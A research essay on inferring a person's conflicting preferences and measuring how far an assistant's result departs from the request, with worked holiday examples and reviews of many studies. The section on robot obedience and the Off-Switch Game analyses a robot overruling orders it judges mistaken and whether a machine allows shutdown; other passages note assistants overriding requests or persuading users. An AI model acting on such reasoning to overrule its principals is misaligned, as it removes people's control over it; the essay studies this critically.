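In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) asked how many rankings it takes to explain everything a person would choose. They assumed that an observer knows which option the person would pick from every possible list. A set of rankings explains these choices if, for every list, at least one of the rankings places the chosen option above all the others on the list. This ranking can differ from list to list.

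They proved that N − 1 rankings are always enough for N options, so three are enough for the four holidays. Suppose the person would not choose the city break from the full list. Take three rankings, each with a different one of the other holidays first and the city break second. If the person picks the seaside, the solo retreat or the lake house from some list, the ranking that puts it first explains the choice. If they pick the city break, at least one other holiday must be missing from the list. The ranking that puts the missing holiday first then explains the choice, because the city break is the best of what remains.

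There are 20,736 possible patterns of choice among four holidays, where a pattern is one choice from every list of two or more. Three rankings are enough to explain any pattern, even one produced by rolling dice. Quiet, Thrift and Company also supply three rankings, so being able to explain someone's choices with three parts is not evidence that those parts exist.

An explanation that uses fewer rankings is more informative. Kalai and colleagues also proved that as the number of options grows, the share of choice patterns explainable by fewer than N − 1 rankings shrinks towards zero. If someone's choices among many options fit just two rankings, the fit is very unlikely to be an accident. In a classic example, a diner picks chicken when the menu offers chicken and steak, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. Explaining this with two rankings makes sense, because a kitchen that serves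 frog's legs can probably cook a good steak.

But the smallest set of rankings that explains a person's choices can also be the wrong one. The polite guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake has one ranking of slices and a wish to be polite. Explaining the guest's choices with rankings of slices alone takes three rankings for a cake cut into eight and four for a cake cut into sixteen. None of these rankings represents the wish to be polite, and their number depends on how many slices there are. Similarly, a voter who always picks the middle candidate on a left-right scale may be balancing two opposed considerations. With 100 candidates, explaining that voter's choices takes more than 40 rankings, so an observer using this method could find dozens of parts in preferences that have only two.

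An observer can also make the opposite error and miss parts that exist. Suppose the person settles every choice of holiday by majority vote among their parts, which puts the solo retreat first, then the lake house, the seaside and the city break. These choices all fit a single ranking, which is the same as Quiet's, so an observer would conclude that this person wants only rest. Thrift's liking for the city break and Company's intense dislike of the retreat never affect a choice. The person's choices therefore don't reveal a part that keeps losing, which is a serious problem for recombination, since one of its main purposes is to help such parts.

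Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, found that even if an observer has a complete theory of how a person's selves combine to reach a decision, there are typically no choices that could prove the observer wrong unless something limits the number of selves. They measured inconsistency by counting how often an extra option that the person doesn't take changes their choice, as the cherry pie did for Morgenbesser. The range of behaviour that the theory is guaranteed to explain grows linearly with the number of selves the observer allows.

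An assistant that adds a part to its model of the person's preferences whenever the person surprises it can explain any choice, so it will never learn that the model is bad. The assistant could have invented the promise to a friend in this way if its only evidence is that the person turned down the lake house. The promise would be much more credible if the person had mentioned the friend last week, because the assistant would then have evidence for it besides the choice it is meant to explain.

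Some models limit the number of selves in advance. *Torn between want and should* (Borah and Garg, 2020) gives a person exactly two, one for what they want to do and one for what they think they should do. In every choice, the person first eliminates the worst options by one self's ranking. Because the procedure and the number of selves are fixed, behaviour can contradict the model. But the economists chose the number two, and the model would have to fit a person with three motives into two selves.

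### What it costs to narrow the possibilities

All the ways of ruling out the unwanted explanations add something that the person's choices don't contain.

| Added assumption | What an observer can then do | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| People choose what they prefer, apart from random slips | Infer one set of preferences from repeated choices | Regular mistakes look like preferences |
| People have particular known biases, such as giving the near future too much weight | Infer the preferences and the strength of each bias together | Any bias missing from the list looks like a preference |
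| A fixed number of parts combine by a known rule | Find choices that would contradict the model | The designer picks the number and the rule, and several sets of parts may still fit |
| We can interpret the steps of someone's decision procedure | Separate motives that lead to the same behaviour | Nobody can yet do this for a human brain |
| People's judgments about each other's mistakes are roughly right | Rule out absurd accounts, such as the person who always acts against their wishes | The judgments vary with culture and with how someone asks |

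What an assistant infers about a person's preferences depends on how it assumes they make choices. For example, someone might always book expensive hotels late at night and regret it in the morning. An assistant that allows only for random slips will conclude that the person likes expensive hotels. If it also allows for impatience, it may conclude that they like saving money but struggle to do so when tired. If it models the person as two selves, it could treat the booking as one self's choice against the other's wishes. All three accounts could predict next week's booking equally well, but they give the assistant different reasons to help with it or to suggest waiting until morning.

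Learning preferences may still be possible despite these theorems, because they consider only what follows from choices, and people also explain themselves, apologise, complain and keep promises. Language models are trained on a great deal of human writing about motives and mistakes, so they probably start with many of the assumptions that people share. Those assumptions make a model unlikely to conclude that someone always acts against their wishes. But an assistant would usually have to choose between several plausible accounts of one person, and the shared assumptions don't ensure that it will choose correctly.

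### Dimensions found across many people

Machine learning researchers have looked for the components of preference in large collections of comparisons. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) start with a reward model, a program that learns from people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers to give each answer a single score. They wanted to split that score into components such as humour or safety without asking anyone to label them.

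A language model represents each answer, together with its prompt, as a list of numbers, 2,048 of them in the smallest model the researchers used. For each of about 550,000 pairs of answers, they subtracted the rejected answer's list from the preferred answer's. They then applied principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to these differences. It finds the direction in which the differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction can score answers on its own, so they call the result a decomposed reward model.

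The method describes a particular user as a weighted mixture of these directions:

w = k₁w₁ + k₂w₂ + … + k_d w_d.

Here w₁, w₂ and so on are the directions, and k₁, k₂ and so on are the user's weights. The system checks how well each direction predicts a few of the user's own comparisons and gives more weight to the directions that predict them well.

Luo and colleagues tested this on five kinds of preference, including humour, scientific rigour and user-friendliness, using five sample comparisons to set the weights for each. Principal components raised accuracy over an ordinary single score from 71.4 to 90.0 percent with the smaller of two reward models, and from 84.4 to 93.1 percent with the larger. Random directions weighted using the same five samples reached 84.8 percent on the smaller model and up to 87.5 percent on the larger, so about 70 percent of the first gain and a third of the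 second did not depend on finding meaningful directions. The principal components still did better, which suggests that they capture something real about how people's preferences vary.

It is less clear that the dimensions capture parts of any one person's preferences. The comparisons came from many human raters, and some of the labels came from GPT models. In pooled data like this, disagreement between people can look the same as conflict within one person. If half of a group always want the cheapest hotel and the other half always want the quietest, the analysis could find a clear dimension running from cheap to quiet, even though nobody in the group feels torn between the two.

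The directions are also at right angles because the technique requires it, not because human psychology works that way. The scores for Quiet and Company are identical on all three holidays with the partner and differ only on the solo retreat. A method that requires unrelated directions would tend to find what the two have in common and what separates them, rather than Quiet and Company themselves. The labels don't match the directions neatly either. In the smaller model, the same direction was the best predictor of both humour and user-friendliness. Luo and colleagues didn't examine the thousands of directions by hand to see what each one meant.

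Even when the weights are fitted to a real user, they produce a single mixture, w, which describes the user's combined preferences and gives each answer one score. Countless other sets of directions could be combined to give the same w and would predict the user's choices equally well, so a good fit isn't evidence for one way of dividing those preferences into parts over another. The tests also used benchmark categories instead of individual people. The method may give an assistant useful terms for describing someone's tastes, but an assistant that knows a user likes humorous answers is still far from knowing what the user would give up to get them.

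### Motives inferred from one person's behaviour

Other methods learn the preferences of individual users. In 2024, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues introduced PREDICT, in which a language model guesses the preferences behind a user's behaviour, breaks the guesses into smaller components, and checks each component against several examples. They tested it in a simple grid world and on writing tasks, using simulated users whose preferences they had set in advance. Setting the preferences let them compare the guesses with the right answers, but it meant that every user had a clearly defined list of components to find.

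*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to infer real people's motives from records such as chat logs or screenshots of their computers. The system first turns these records into short factual observations. In one example, a user called Amy asks a chatbot to make her paper sound more theoretical, then rejects the new draft as too pretentious. A language model looks for groups of observations that conflict or form a recurring pattern, and suggests a motive behind each group. It then groups these suggestions in the same way to reach more general conclusions, and can repeat the process over many days of records.

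One observation can belong to several groups. An afternoon spent on administrative tasks might suggest that a user is overcommitted if they have also volunteered for extra work, or that they are avoiding urgent projects if they have several unfinished. This flexibility is the main advantage of the method, because human behaviour often has several causes. It also brings back the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described, because the afternoon supports either explanation and the choice depends on which one the language model rates as more plausible.

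Zhao and colleagues collected 174 ratings that compared the system's conclusions with those of an existing method for modelling users. On a scale from −3 to 3, the system's conclusions averaged 1.17 for depth and 1.30 for accuracy, while the existing method's averaged −0.37 and 1.72. Zhao and colleagues describe this as greater depth without a sacrifice in accuracy, although the average accuracy was somewhat lower. The lower accuracy is unsurprising, because a statement like "Amy uses this program to write her paper" is easier to get right than a claim about why she likes it.

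They also built an assistant called Dawn, which observed 12 people's computer use for at least four days and proposed actions based on what it inferred. Across 140 ratings of 35 tasks, these actions were significantly better at addressing the participants' underlying needs and just as useful in the short term. This is the most direct evidence so far that inferring motives can help a real person. But the study is small, and participants could have welcomed the suggestions even if the inferred motives were wrong. For example, a busy person will appreciate time set aside for reading whether they love learning or feel guilty about falling behind.

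Another reason ratings are a weak test of motives is that people readily accept plausible descriptions of their own character, such as those in horoscopes. And because the system is instructed to look for tensions, it will probably find some in almost anyone's week. The holiday assistant's conclusion that its user feared living alone would score well for depth. To test it properly, someone would have to predict what else the user would do if it were true, then check whether they did it.

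### Showing compared with telling

Many of these problems would disappear if people could describe what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tests how well people do this by comparing how well an AI agent predicts their next choices from their written instructions and from their past choices.

Participants first made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. Some choices were easy, such as when one lottery was clearly better. Others were hard, and some tested for well-known inconsistencies in how people handle risk. They then wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose for them. They could look at their earlier choices while writing, and had to spend at least a minute on the instructions. Next, they decided whether an agent acting for them should receive their choices or their instructions. Finally, they made 13 new choices between similar lotteries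 themselves.

Each person's bonus could depend on their own choices or on an agent's, so they had a reason to take both seriously. Ellis and Huang didn't tell them that the last 13 choices would measure the agents' accuracy, because people might have tried to make those choices match their instructions. The researchers excluded people who wrote nothing useful or pasted text into their instructions, which left 267 participants.

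The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5. Data-AI, the agent that saw the 13 past choices, correctly predicted 74 percent of the new ones. Prompt-AI, which saw the written instructions, predicted 71 percent. The difference is statistically significant but small, less than half a question out of 13. An agent with no information about the person predicted 65 percent, so the past choices added nine percentage points and the instructions added six.

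| Information given to the agent | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 past choices | 74% |

Two hard choices, or two that tested for inconsistency, were enough to match the written instructions, but two easy ones weren't, presumably because almost everyone answers easy questions the same way. This suggests that an assistant could learn as much from a couple of well-chosen questions as from a paragraph of explanation.

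Language can convey the information in a person's choices, but people seem to leave much of it out when they write instructions. When Claude wrote instructions from someone's 13 choices, an agent that saw only those instructions did about as well as Data-AI. Claude's instructions were more than six times as long as people's, and used words like "expected" and "value" where people wrote about the "highest" prize or the "chance" of winning.

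Data-AI was more accurate than Prompt-AI for 46 percent of participants and less accurate for 28 percent, with ties for the rest. Data-AI's advantage was larger for people whose choices were less consistent with standard theory. Such a person might, for example, prefer a sure prize to a four-in-five chance of a larger one, but prefer a one-in-five chance of the larger prize to a one-in-four chance of the smaller. Under expected utility theory, the preference shouldn't change when both probabilities are divided by four.

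Participants could show up to four inconsistencies of this general kind. Among people who showed none, the two agents did about equally well. Each inconsistency lowered Prompt-AI's accuracy by about 4.1 percentage points and Data-AI's by about 2.6. Ellis and Huang suggest that people with inconsistencies may have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words but still show in their choices.

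That would fit the idea of a person with several parts, but people who choose carelessly are also inconsistent and hard to predict. Carelessness alone should have hurt both agents and narrowed the gap between them. The gap widened instead, which is some support for Ellis and Huang's interpretation. But this doesn't identify any parts, because one person with an unusual attitude to probability would produce the same results.

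The participants were also poor judges of which agent understood them. Among those for whom one agent was more accurate, 56 percent picked that agent, which isn't significantly better than chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the problem was their expectations. Those who picked Prompt-AI expected it to do better, but on average it did worse. Those who picked Data-AI were right on average that it would do better, but they greatly overestimated its advantage.

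If people can't tell which of two agents will choose lotteries as they would, users asked to approve an AI's model of their parts may not notice that it gives Thrift too much weight. But the participants had to choose between two sources of information without seeing either agent's predictions. Someone who can read a list of their supposed parts, or talk to them as in InnerPond, has more information to judge by.

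### When words and choices disagree

Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4 in place of Claude, and the main results were similar. But instructions written by GPT predicted only 71 percent of choices, no better than those written by people. When GPT worked from Claude's instructions instead, it predicted 74 percent, so the weakness was in how GPT wrote the instructions.

Ellis and Huang also gave an agent the person's instructions and past choices. With Claude, the two sources led to different predictions in 25 percent of cases, and the agent followed the instructions in 67 percent of those. With GPT, the sources conflicted in 28 percent of cases, and the agent followed the instructions in 49 percent of those. The researchers think the gap may reflect differences in how the two companies train their models, but they didn't test that explanation.

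Every question had two options, so when Claude's prediction from past choices conflicted with its prediction from the instructions, exactly one was right. The overall accuracy figures imply that the prediction from past choices was right in about 56 percent of these cases, so Claude favoured the less accurate source by following the instructions two times out of three. Whether that was a fault depends on what the agent is for. An agent meant to predict people's choices should follow the better evidence, but someone who writes "never take the risky option" may be trying to choose differently than they did before.

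In this experiment, the person's later choices counted as correct by definition. That is reasonable for choices about small lotteries, but less so when someone scrolls late into the night and tells their assistant to stop them. Ellis and Huang note that when stated and revealed preferences diverge because of impatience or a wish to look good, it may be unclear what the person truly prefers. In that case, predicting the scrolling more accurately wouldn't settle what the assistant should do.

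### Predicting choices without finding parts

None of these predictions required modelling the parts of anyone's preferences separately. Ellis and Huang also tried a standard economic model with a single utility function, fitted to each person's attitude to risk. It predicted 75 percent of the new choices correctly, an accuracy statistically no different from Data-AI's. Yet the two made the same prediction only 80 percent of the time, and where they differed, each must have been right about half the time. Two methods can therefore be equally accurate overall and still lead to different recommendations for the same people in a fifth of cases.

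To justify its extra complexity, a model of parts should predict how a person's choices change when their reasons change. Suppose the person in the holiday example decides by adding up the three parts' scores, so they choose the solo retreat by 21 to 20. If their employer offers to pay for any of the four holidays, Thrift no longer affects the choice, and the lake house wins by 14 to 11 on Quiet and Company alone. An assistant that had learned only the person's final ranking would still expect them to choose the retreat. If they switched to the lake house, that would be evidence that saving money had been a separate consideration, and of roughly how much it had counted.

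A single utility function that included the price would predict the same switch, so such a test can reveal separate reasons but can't show that the person has separate selves. Recombination doesn't require separate selves, as long as each reason ranks the options. An assistant could learn about common reasons such as price, noise and company by watching how choices change over many trips. It would do better to ask about the promise to the friend by the sea, which may affect only one trip in a lifetime.

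## How far the result departs from what one person asked for

An assistant with a model of Quiet, Thrift and Company might propose the lake house or the solo retreat to someone who asked for the seaside. Most people would call the retreat the bigger departure, because the partner stays at home. Comparing assistants, or limiting how far they may depart from a request, requires a numerical measure of departure, but the obvious measures give conflicting results even in this simple case.

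### Comparing rankings

Kendall's tau is a standard statistic for comparing two rankings. To calculate it, we count the pairs of options that both rankings put in the same order, subtract the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divide by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1 and exactly opposite rankings score −1. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran suggest this statistic for measuring conflict between the layers of a person's preferences when only the order of the options is reliable.

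Four holidays make six pairs. Quiet and Thrift order two of the pairs differently, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.33. Quiet and Company order three differently, for a tau of 0. Thrift and Company order five differently, for a tau of −0.67, and match only in ranking the lake house above the seaside.

We can also measure departure with tau by comparing a procedure's ranking with the one the person would reach by their usual majority vote.

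| Procedure | Ranking, best first | Pairs reversed | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's majority vote | Retreat, lake, seaside, city | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of scores, equal weights | Retreat, lake, city, seaside | 1 | 0.67 |
| Nash product, measured from zero | Lake, city, seaside, retreat | 4 | −0.33 |

By this measure, adding up the scores is fairly faithful to the person, even though it picks a holiday alone. Nash bargaining counts as a drastic departure, even though it picks a holiday with their partner that is much closer to the one they requested.

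The person never ranked the options, though. They asked for a holiday and compared only the seaside and the city, so the order of the other five pairs comes from a vote they never held. Tau also counts every reversed pair equally, even though swapping the first two options changes the booking and swapping the last two doesn't.

### Judging by what happens afterwards

Researchers could instead wait to see what the person chooses after learning about all four holidays. Ellis and Huang did this with lotteries, treating people's later choices as the correct answers. If the assistant books the retreat this year and the person books the lake house next year, the retreat was probably a mistake. A researcher could measure how bad the mistake was by asking how much the person would have paid to swap.

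This works well if the person's preferences stay the same. But someone who has spent a week alone may have come to like it, and then the retreat will look like a good choice because it changed what they like. *Constructive Alignment* recounts an analysis by Carroll and colleagues of which moment's preferences different training methods favour. Systems that imitate people favour the preferences people had at the start, systems trained on ratings favour what people think afterwards, and recommender systems favour whatever holds attention now. The same holiday could count as a large loss when judged at one of these moments and no loss at another.

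The share of requests that an assistant overrides is easier to count, but it doesn't reflect how serious each override is. Moving someone to a quieter room and cancelling their partner's ticket each count as one. An assistant could also keep its share at zero by persuading people to change their requests before it acts.

Finally, researchers could explain the result to the person and see whether they accept it. This is close to Yudkowsky's idea of distance, except that he graded conclusions by how hard they would be to explain. This measure respects the person's authority more than the others do, provided the assistant asks before it acts. However, it rewards persuasive explanations, and people can't object to a change that nobody mentions.

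### A robot that may disobey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to formally analyze how much reward is lost when a robot obeys a person. In its model, the person gives the robot an order in every round, and the robot decides whether to follow it. The reward from an action is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the person values it. Both the person and the robot try to maximize this reward, but only the person knows the weights, so the robot must infer them from the orders.

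The person sometimes gives the wrong order. The probability of ordering action a is proportional to

exp(value of a / β),

so better actions are more likely, but any action is possible. When β is close to zero, the person almost always orders the best action, and when it is very large, they order at random.

Two quantities describe the robot's behaviour. Its obedience, O, is the probability that it follows the order. Its autonomy advantage, Δ, is the extra reward it expects to get compared with always obeying:

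Δ = E[reward from the robot's action − reward from the ordered action].

Whenever the robot obeys, it gains nothing over obeying, so a positive Δ requires some disobedience.

The holidays fit this model if the parts' scores are the features. If the person truly gives the three parts equal weight, the retreat is worth 21, the lake house 20, the city 19 and the seaside 17. With β at 2, the value Milli and colleagues used in their simulations, the person would order the retreat 47 percent of the time and the seaside 6 percent. A robot that knew the weights would always book the retreat, overruling the person more than half the time and gaining an average of 0.9 points a trip over following every order. With β at 1, the person makes fewer mistakes, so the robot follows 66 percent of orders and gains only 0.5 points.

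Milli and colleagues proved that this trade-off is general. The best possible robot averages over all the weights the person might have, given their orders so far, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Its expected reward is never lower than an obedient robot's, and it obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake. As any robot of this type learns the true weights, its advantage approaches the maximum and it obeys only the orders that are right. People who make more mistakes can eventually gain more from the robot, but it takes longer to learn from them because their orders are less informative.

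The theorem is a good argument against blind obedience, but it assumes much of what is disputed about recombination. It assumes that the person has one true set of weights, knows it, and makes mistakes only when giving orders. Someone whose motives conflict may have no settled weights for the robot to discover. The reward also depends only on which action the robot takes, so being overruled does not in itself lower the person's reward. If each overruling took two points off that reward, a robot that always booked the retreat would leave the person worse off on average than one that always obeyed.

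### When the robot's model is wrong

All of this assumes the robot knows which features matter. Suppose it knows only about rest, money and company, and assumes nobody gives these a negative weight. The lake house beats the seaside on all three, so no such weights can explain an order to choose the seaside, and the robot refuses it. If the robot allows negative weights, it can obey, but it might conclude that the person enjoys wasting money. Once the robot also knows about the promise to the friend by the sea, the order makes sense.

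Milli and colleagues examined this problem in simulations with ten possible actions and ten randomly generated features. A robot whose model left out some of the features obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model included extra features that the person didn't care about obeyed more than a robot with the correct model. It still gained from disobeying, and eventually gained as much as a robot with the correct model.

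Leaving a part of the person out of the model is therefore much more dangerous than inventing one, at least in these simulations. A robot whose model has enough parts can find a good reason for almost any order, so it has little reason to disobey. However, we learn little about the person from such a model, because it can explain any choice.

Whether the robot follows orders also depends on how it estimates the weights. One simple method picks the weights that make the orders so far most probable, with a cap on how large they can be. A robot that uses this method follows the first order if any weights could make that order the best one, so it follows the first order whenever any other robot that acts on estimated weights would. Misjudging how often the person makes mistakes doesn't change its behavior, because a wrong β scales all its estimated weights equally and leaves the best action unchanged.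 The same error can change what the theoretically best robot does.

Milli and colleagues used the result about the first order to build a test for a bad model. The robot obeys every order during a trial period. After each order, it estimates the weights from that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the same action based on that estimate. With a good model, the actions should almost always match. If they often don't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying after the trial. Otherwise, it starts acting on its own estimates. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing and just as well when none were.

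The same test would be harder to use on holidays. Ten trips might take ten years, and the promise to the friend might not affect any of them. A model that explains ordinary trips well would pass the test but fail on the one occasion when the promise mattered.

Researchers call this kind of model an assistance game. The person and the machine share a reward, but only the person knows what it is. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) found that whether a machine lets a person switch it off depends on how uncertain the machine is about the reward and how rational the person is. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues applied similar reasoning to objectives that people write down. Their machine treats a stated objective as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind, and acts cautiously in others.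 On that view, the request for the seaside is good evidence that the person prefers it to the city, but weak evidence about a lake house they had never considered.

Carroll and colleagues later dropped the assumption that the weights stay fixed. In their model, the machine's actions can change what the person wants. Obedience then becomes a less reliable measure, because the machine may have influenced the orders it follows.

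### What people click and what they say they want

Social media companies have long used ranking algorithms that act on inferred preferences. These algorithms predict which posts a user will like, reply to or linger over, and put those first. Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter's algorithm in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025), comparing its results with what users said they wanted.

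In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants then read the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Twitter users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall than the tweets in the chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about that side. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets they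 wanted.

The researchers also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's answers and kept the top ten. The new lists were less angry and less partisan, mostly because they contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Following what people say they want is more faithful to them, but it may give them more of what they already believe.

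The audit covers a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The algorithm had already selected about half the tweets available for re-ranking. Opening an app is a much vaguer request than asking for a week by the sea, so the audit measures how far the results depart from people's stated wishes rather than from an instruction.

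Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a clearer mismatch in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their values and used a language model to label the values that posts expressed, such as tradition or caring for others. They compared the two using Spearman's rank correlation, which, like Kendall's tau, runs from −1 to 1. Users' values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that the algorithm promoted.

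The replies people write may explain part of this. The posts that users liked or shared mostly matched their values. The posts they replied to matched much less well, and for Democrats ran slightly against their values, perhaps because people reply to argue. Only 6.8 percent of recorded reactions were replies, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A system that counts arguing as interest will show people more posts to argue with. Epstein and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, and their data on individual reactions came from only 149 people. In a second study, the mismatch remained for Democrats but disappeared for Republicans.

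### Old preferences and new requests

Chatbots increasingly keep notes about their users, such as "prefers short answers" or "likes to save money". These notes are the closest that everyday assistants come to a learned set of parts. Each may record something the person wants, but usually not how much it matters or when it applies. Someone who once asked for cheap hotels may find that the chatbot tries to save them money in every later conversation.

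The clearest conflict arises when the person changes their mind. *TEPA* (2026) describes a test in which new feedback contradicts an agent's stored profile of the user. After a complete reversal, an agent that added notes but never removed any succeeded 14 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for an agent with no memory. A system that checked new notes and withdrew old ones did about as well as the one with no memory. The result depends so much on how the agent stores its notes that these figures don't give a general rate at which agents follow new instructions over old ones.

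In 400 scenarios where a user's circumstances had changed, *STALE* (2026) found that models could recognise an outdated memory and still fail to act on the update. Questions that assumed the old information was still true also easily misled them.

A user's old preference can still be true but not apply to the current task. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a user told an assistant during a personal conversation to work on one task at a time. The assistant saved this as a general rule and applied it to the user's work as well. *Beyond Preference Following* (2026) tests such cases more systematically by pairing stored writing preferences with requests to rewrite a text. Depending on the case, the model should follow the preference, balance it against the task or ignore it.

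In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured how often models misjudge whether to apply a user's preference. They gave ten models the profiles of users who liked, for example, jokes or emojis, and asked for formal messages to people such as tax officials and loan officers. The models applied preferences that didn't belong in 38 to 86 percent of cases. One wrote a tenant's rental history as a comedy routine. The model with the lowest rate also ignored half of the preferences it should have followed, so it was mostly just less responsive to preferences in general.

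When prompted to apply only suitable preferences, the models misused preferences much less often. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of misuse fell from 86 to 13 percent, while the share of suitable preferences it followed fell only from 89 to 85 percent. GPT-5.2's rate of misuse fell from 41 to 22 percent. The models could evidently distinguish many suitable preferences from unsuitable ones but didn't do so by default. None of the users had asked for a message without jokes, though, so Yoon and colleagues were testing whether models inferred what a request implied, not whether they obeyed an explicit instruction.

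Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, tested that kind of understanding directly. In one example, a user who likes strongly rhythmic music asks for something to help them sleep. Four models had to say whether a stored preference should be ignored, play a supporting role or determine the answer. When the right answer was to ignore it, people were correct 86 percent of the time. The models were correct between 6 and 38 percent of the time, even though the prompt reminded them to consider whether each preference applied.

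Memory can also intrude when a question has nothing to do with the user. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) scored models on avoiding unneeded personal details, flattery and repetition. Adding memory lowered overall scores by 26 to 61 percent. On questions unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o-mini scored almost 100 without memory and between 38 and 78 with it, depending on the memory system. Some drop was inevitable, since a model without memory has no personal details to bring up. But the paper also found that models gave the stored notes more than twice as much attention as the user's question, even after allowing for length.

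### Departures that nobody notices

An omission is harder to spot than an out-of-place addition, such as a comedy routine in a loan application. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) studied what assistants leave out because of stored preferences. The test has 100 everyday questions, each with a few critical facts that the user needs. For example, someone with an attached garage might ask where to put a generator in the rain, and a good answer must warn about carbon monoxide.

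The addition of one note, "prefers short, simple answers", made all five models omit critical facts more often.

| Model | Answers missing a critical fact, without the note | With the note | Chose for the user, with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 33% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 15% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 3% |

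The last column covers 20 questions that depend on the user's own priorities, such as which kind of life insurance to buy. Without the note, the models almost never picked an option without explaining the trade-off. With it, most of them sometimes did, though the user had only asked for fewer words.

Between 78 and 96 percent of the answers that left out a critical fact gave no sign that anything was missing. A short answer can still include such a fact, since Gemini warned a user to keep the generator at a distance in a 23-word answer.

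Notes that the models wrote themselves had a smaller effect. After a user mentioned being anxious and hopeless with numbers and forms, the models usually recorded this as a general trait. Four of the five models then left out critical facts on unrelated topics more often, by 5 to 14 percentage points. But when Cahyono used the same conversation without the remark as the baseline, the increase was clear only for DeepSeek.

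None of the simpler measures of departure would detect these omissions. The assistant answered the question, so it didn't override anything, and the user might happily accept the answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) trains a model on users' judgments of replies that use memory in different ways. This is a sensible way to learn when personal details annoy people, but a user who likes a short answer can't mark it down for omitting a warning if they don't know the warning is missing.

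Cahyono tried two remedies in a harder version of the test, where the user was anxious, preferred short answers and asked the assistant to keep it simple. The first told models never to omit important information and to mention any omission. This reduced silent omissions to between 2 and 8 percent of answers, but most of the missing facts stayed missing. Gemini still left out a critical fact in 58 percent of answers, down from 68. The second had the model list the essential points before it received the user's profile, and only then shorten the answer. This restored more of the missing facts than the first remedy in four of the five models.

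As a similar precaution, an assistant that recombines preferences could work out what the request requires before it consults its model of the person's parts, and then tell the person what it changed because of those parts.

### What nobody in these studies measured

None of these studies measured how far a full recombination departs from one person's request. That would require learning the parts of the person's preferences, bargaining among them and comparing the result with the request. Some researchers have tested agents that bargain, but those agents represented different people. The feeds and chatbots departed from people's wishes for cruder reasons, such as treating an argument as a sign of interest or applying an old note too widely. We therefore can't use their error rates to estimate how often a careful recombination would go wrong.

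Some tests cover conflicts within one person. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) describes scenarios in which a long-term goal conflicts with an immediate preference, such as wanting to avoid injury but also wanting extreme workouts. But the scenarios define the assistant's aim as the long-term goal, so which one should take priority is decided in advance.

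A direct test could start by recording what people ask for when they know of only a few options. The researchers would then show everyone the full list, but give only half of them the assistant's recombined proposal with an explanation. If equal numbers in both groups switched from the seaside to the lake house, a longer list of holidays would have been enough. If more people switched in the group that saw the proposal, the researchers would still need to find out whether it had helped them see what they wanted or persuaded them to want something else. They could ask people again after the holiday, including those who had insisted on the seaside.

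## What happens when AI agents negotiate for different people

Most holidays involve more than one person, and the partner in the example has preferences too. Kulveit and Hadshar suggested that each person could have a delegate, an AI agent that learns their preferences and bargains for them. Several research groups have tested delegates, sometimes with real people and real money.

When AI agents negotiate for different people, the deal can miss what someone asked for because their agent misunderstood them, bargained badly, or deliberately conceded something to reach an agreement. These causes have different remedies, but all three can lead to the same deal.

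### Why the couple might not go to the seaside

Suppose the person wants to go to the seaside because of the promise to their friend, while their partner would rather visit a city. Each sends a delegate to negotiate where to go. If the delegates can't agree, the couple stay at home, which both score as zero.

| Holiday (invented example) | Person | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 9 | 3 |
| Lake house | 7 | 6 |
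| Campsite | 5 | 5 |
| City break | 4 | 9 |

Nash bargaining picks the lake house because its product of 42 is higher than the city's 36 and the seaside's 27. The person gets two points less than they would have under their original request, and their partner gets three more. Agreeing on the campsite would be poor bargaining, because the lake house suits both of them better. A delegate that never learned about the promise might also book the lake house, but by mistake, since it would have proposed the lake even to a partner who loved the sea.

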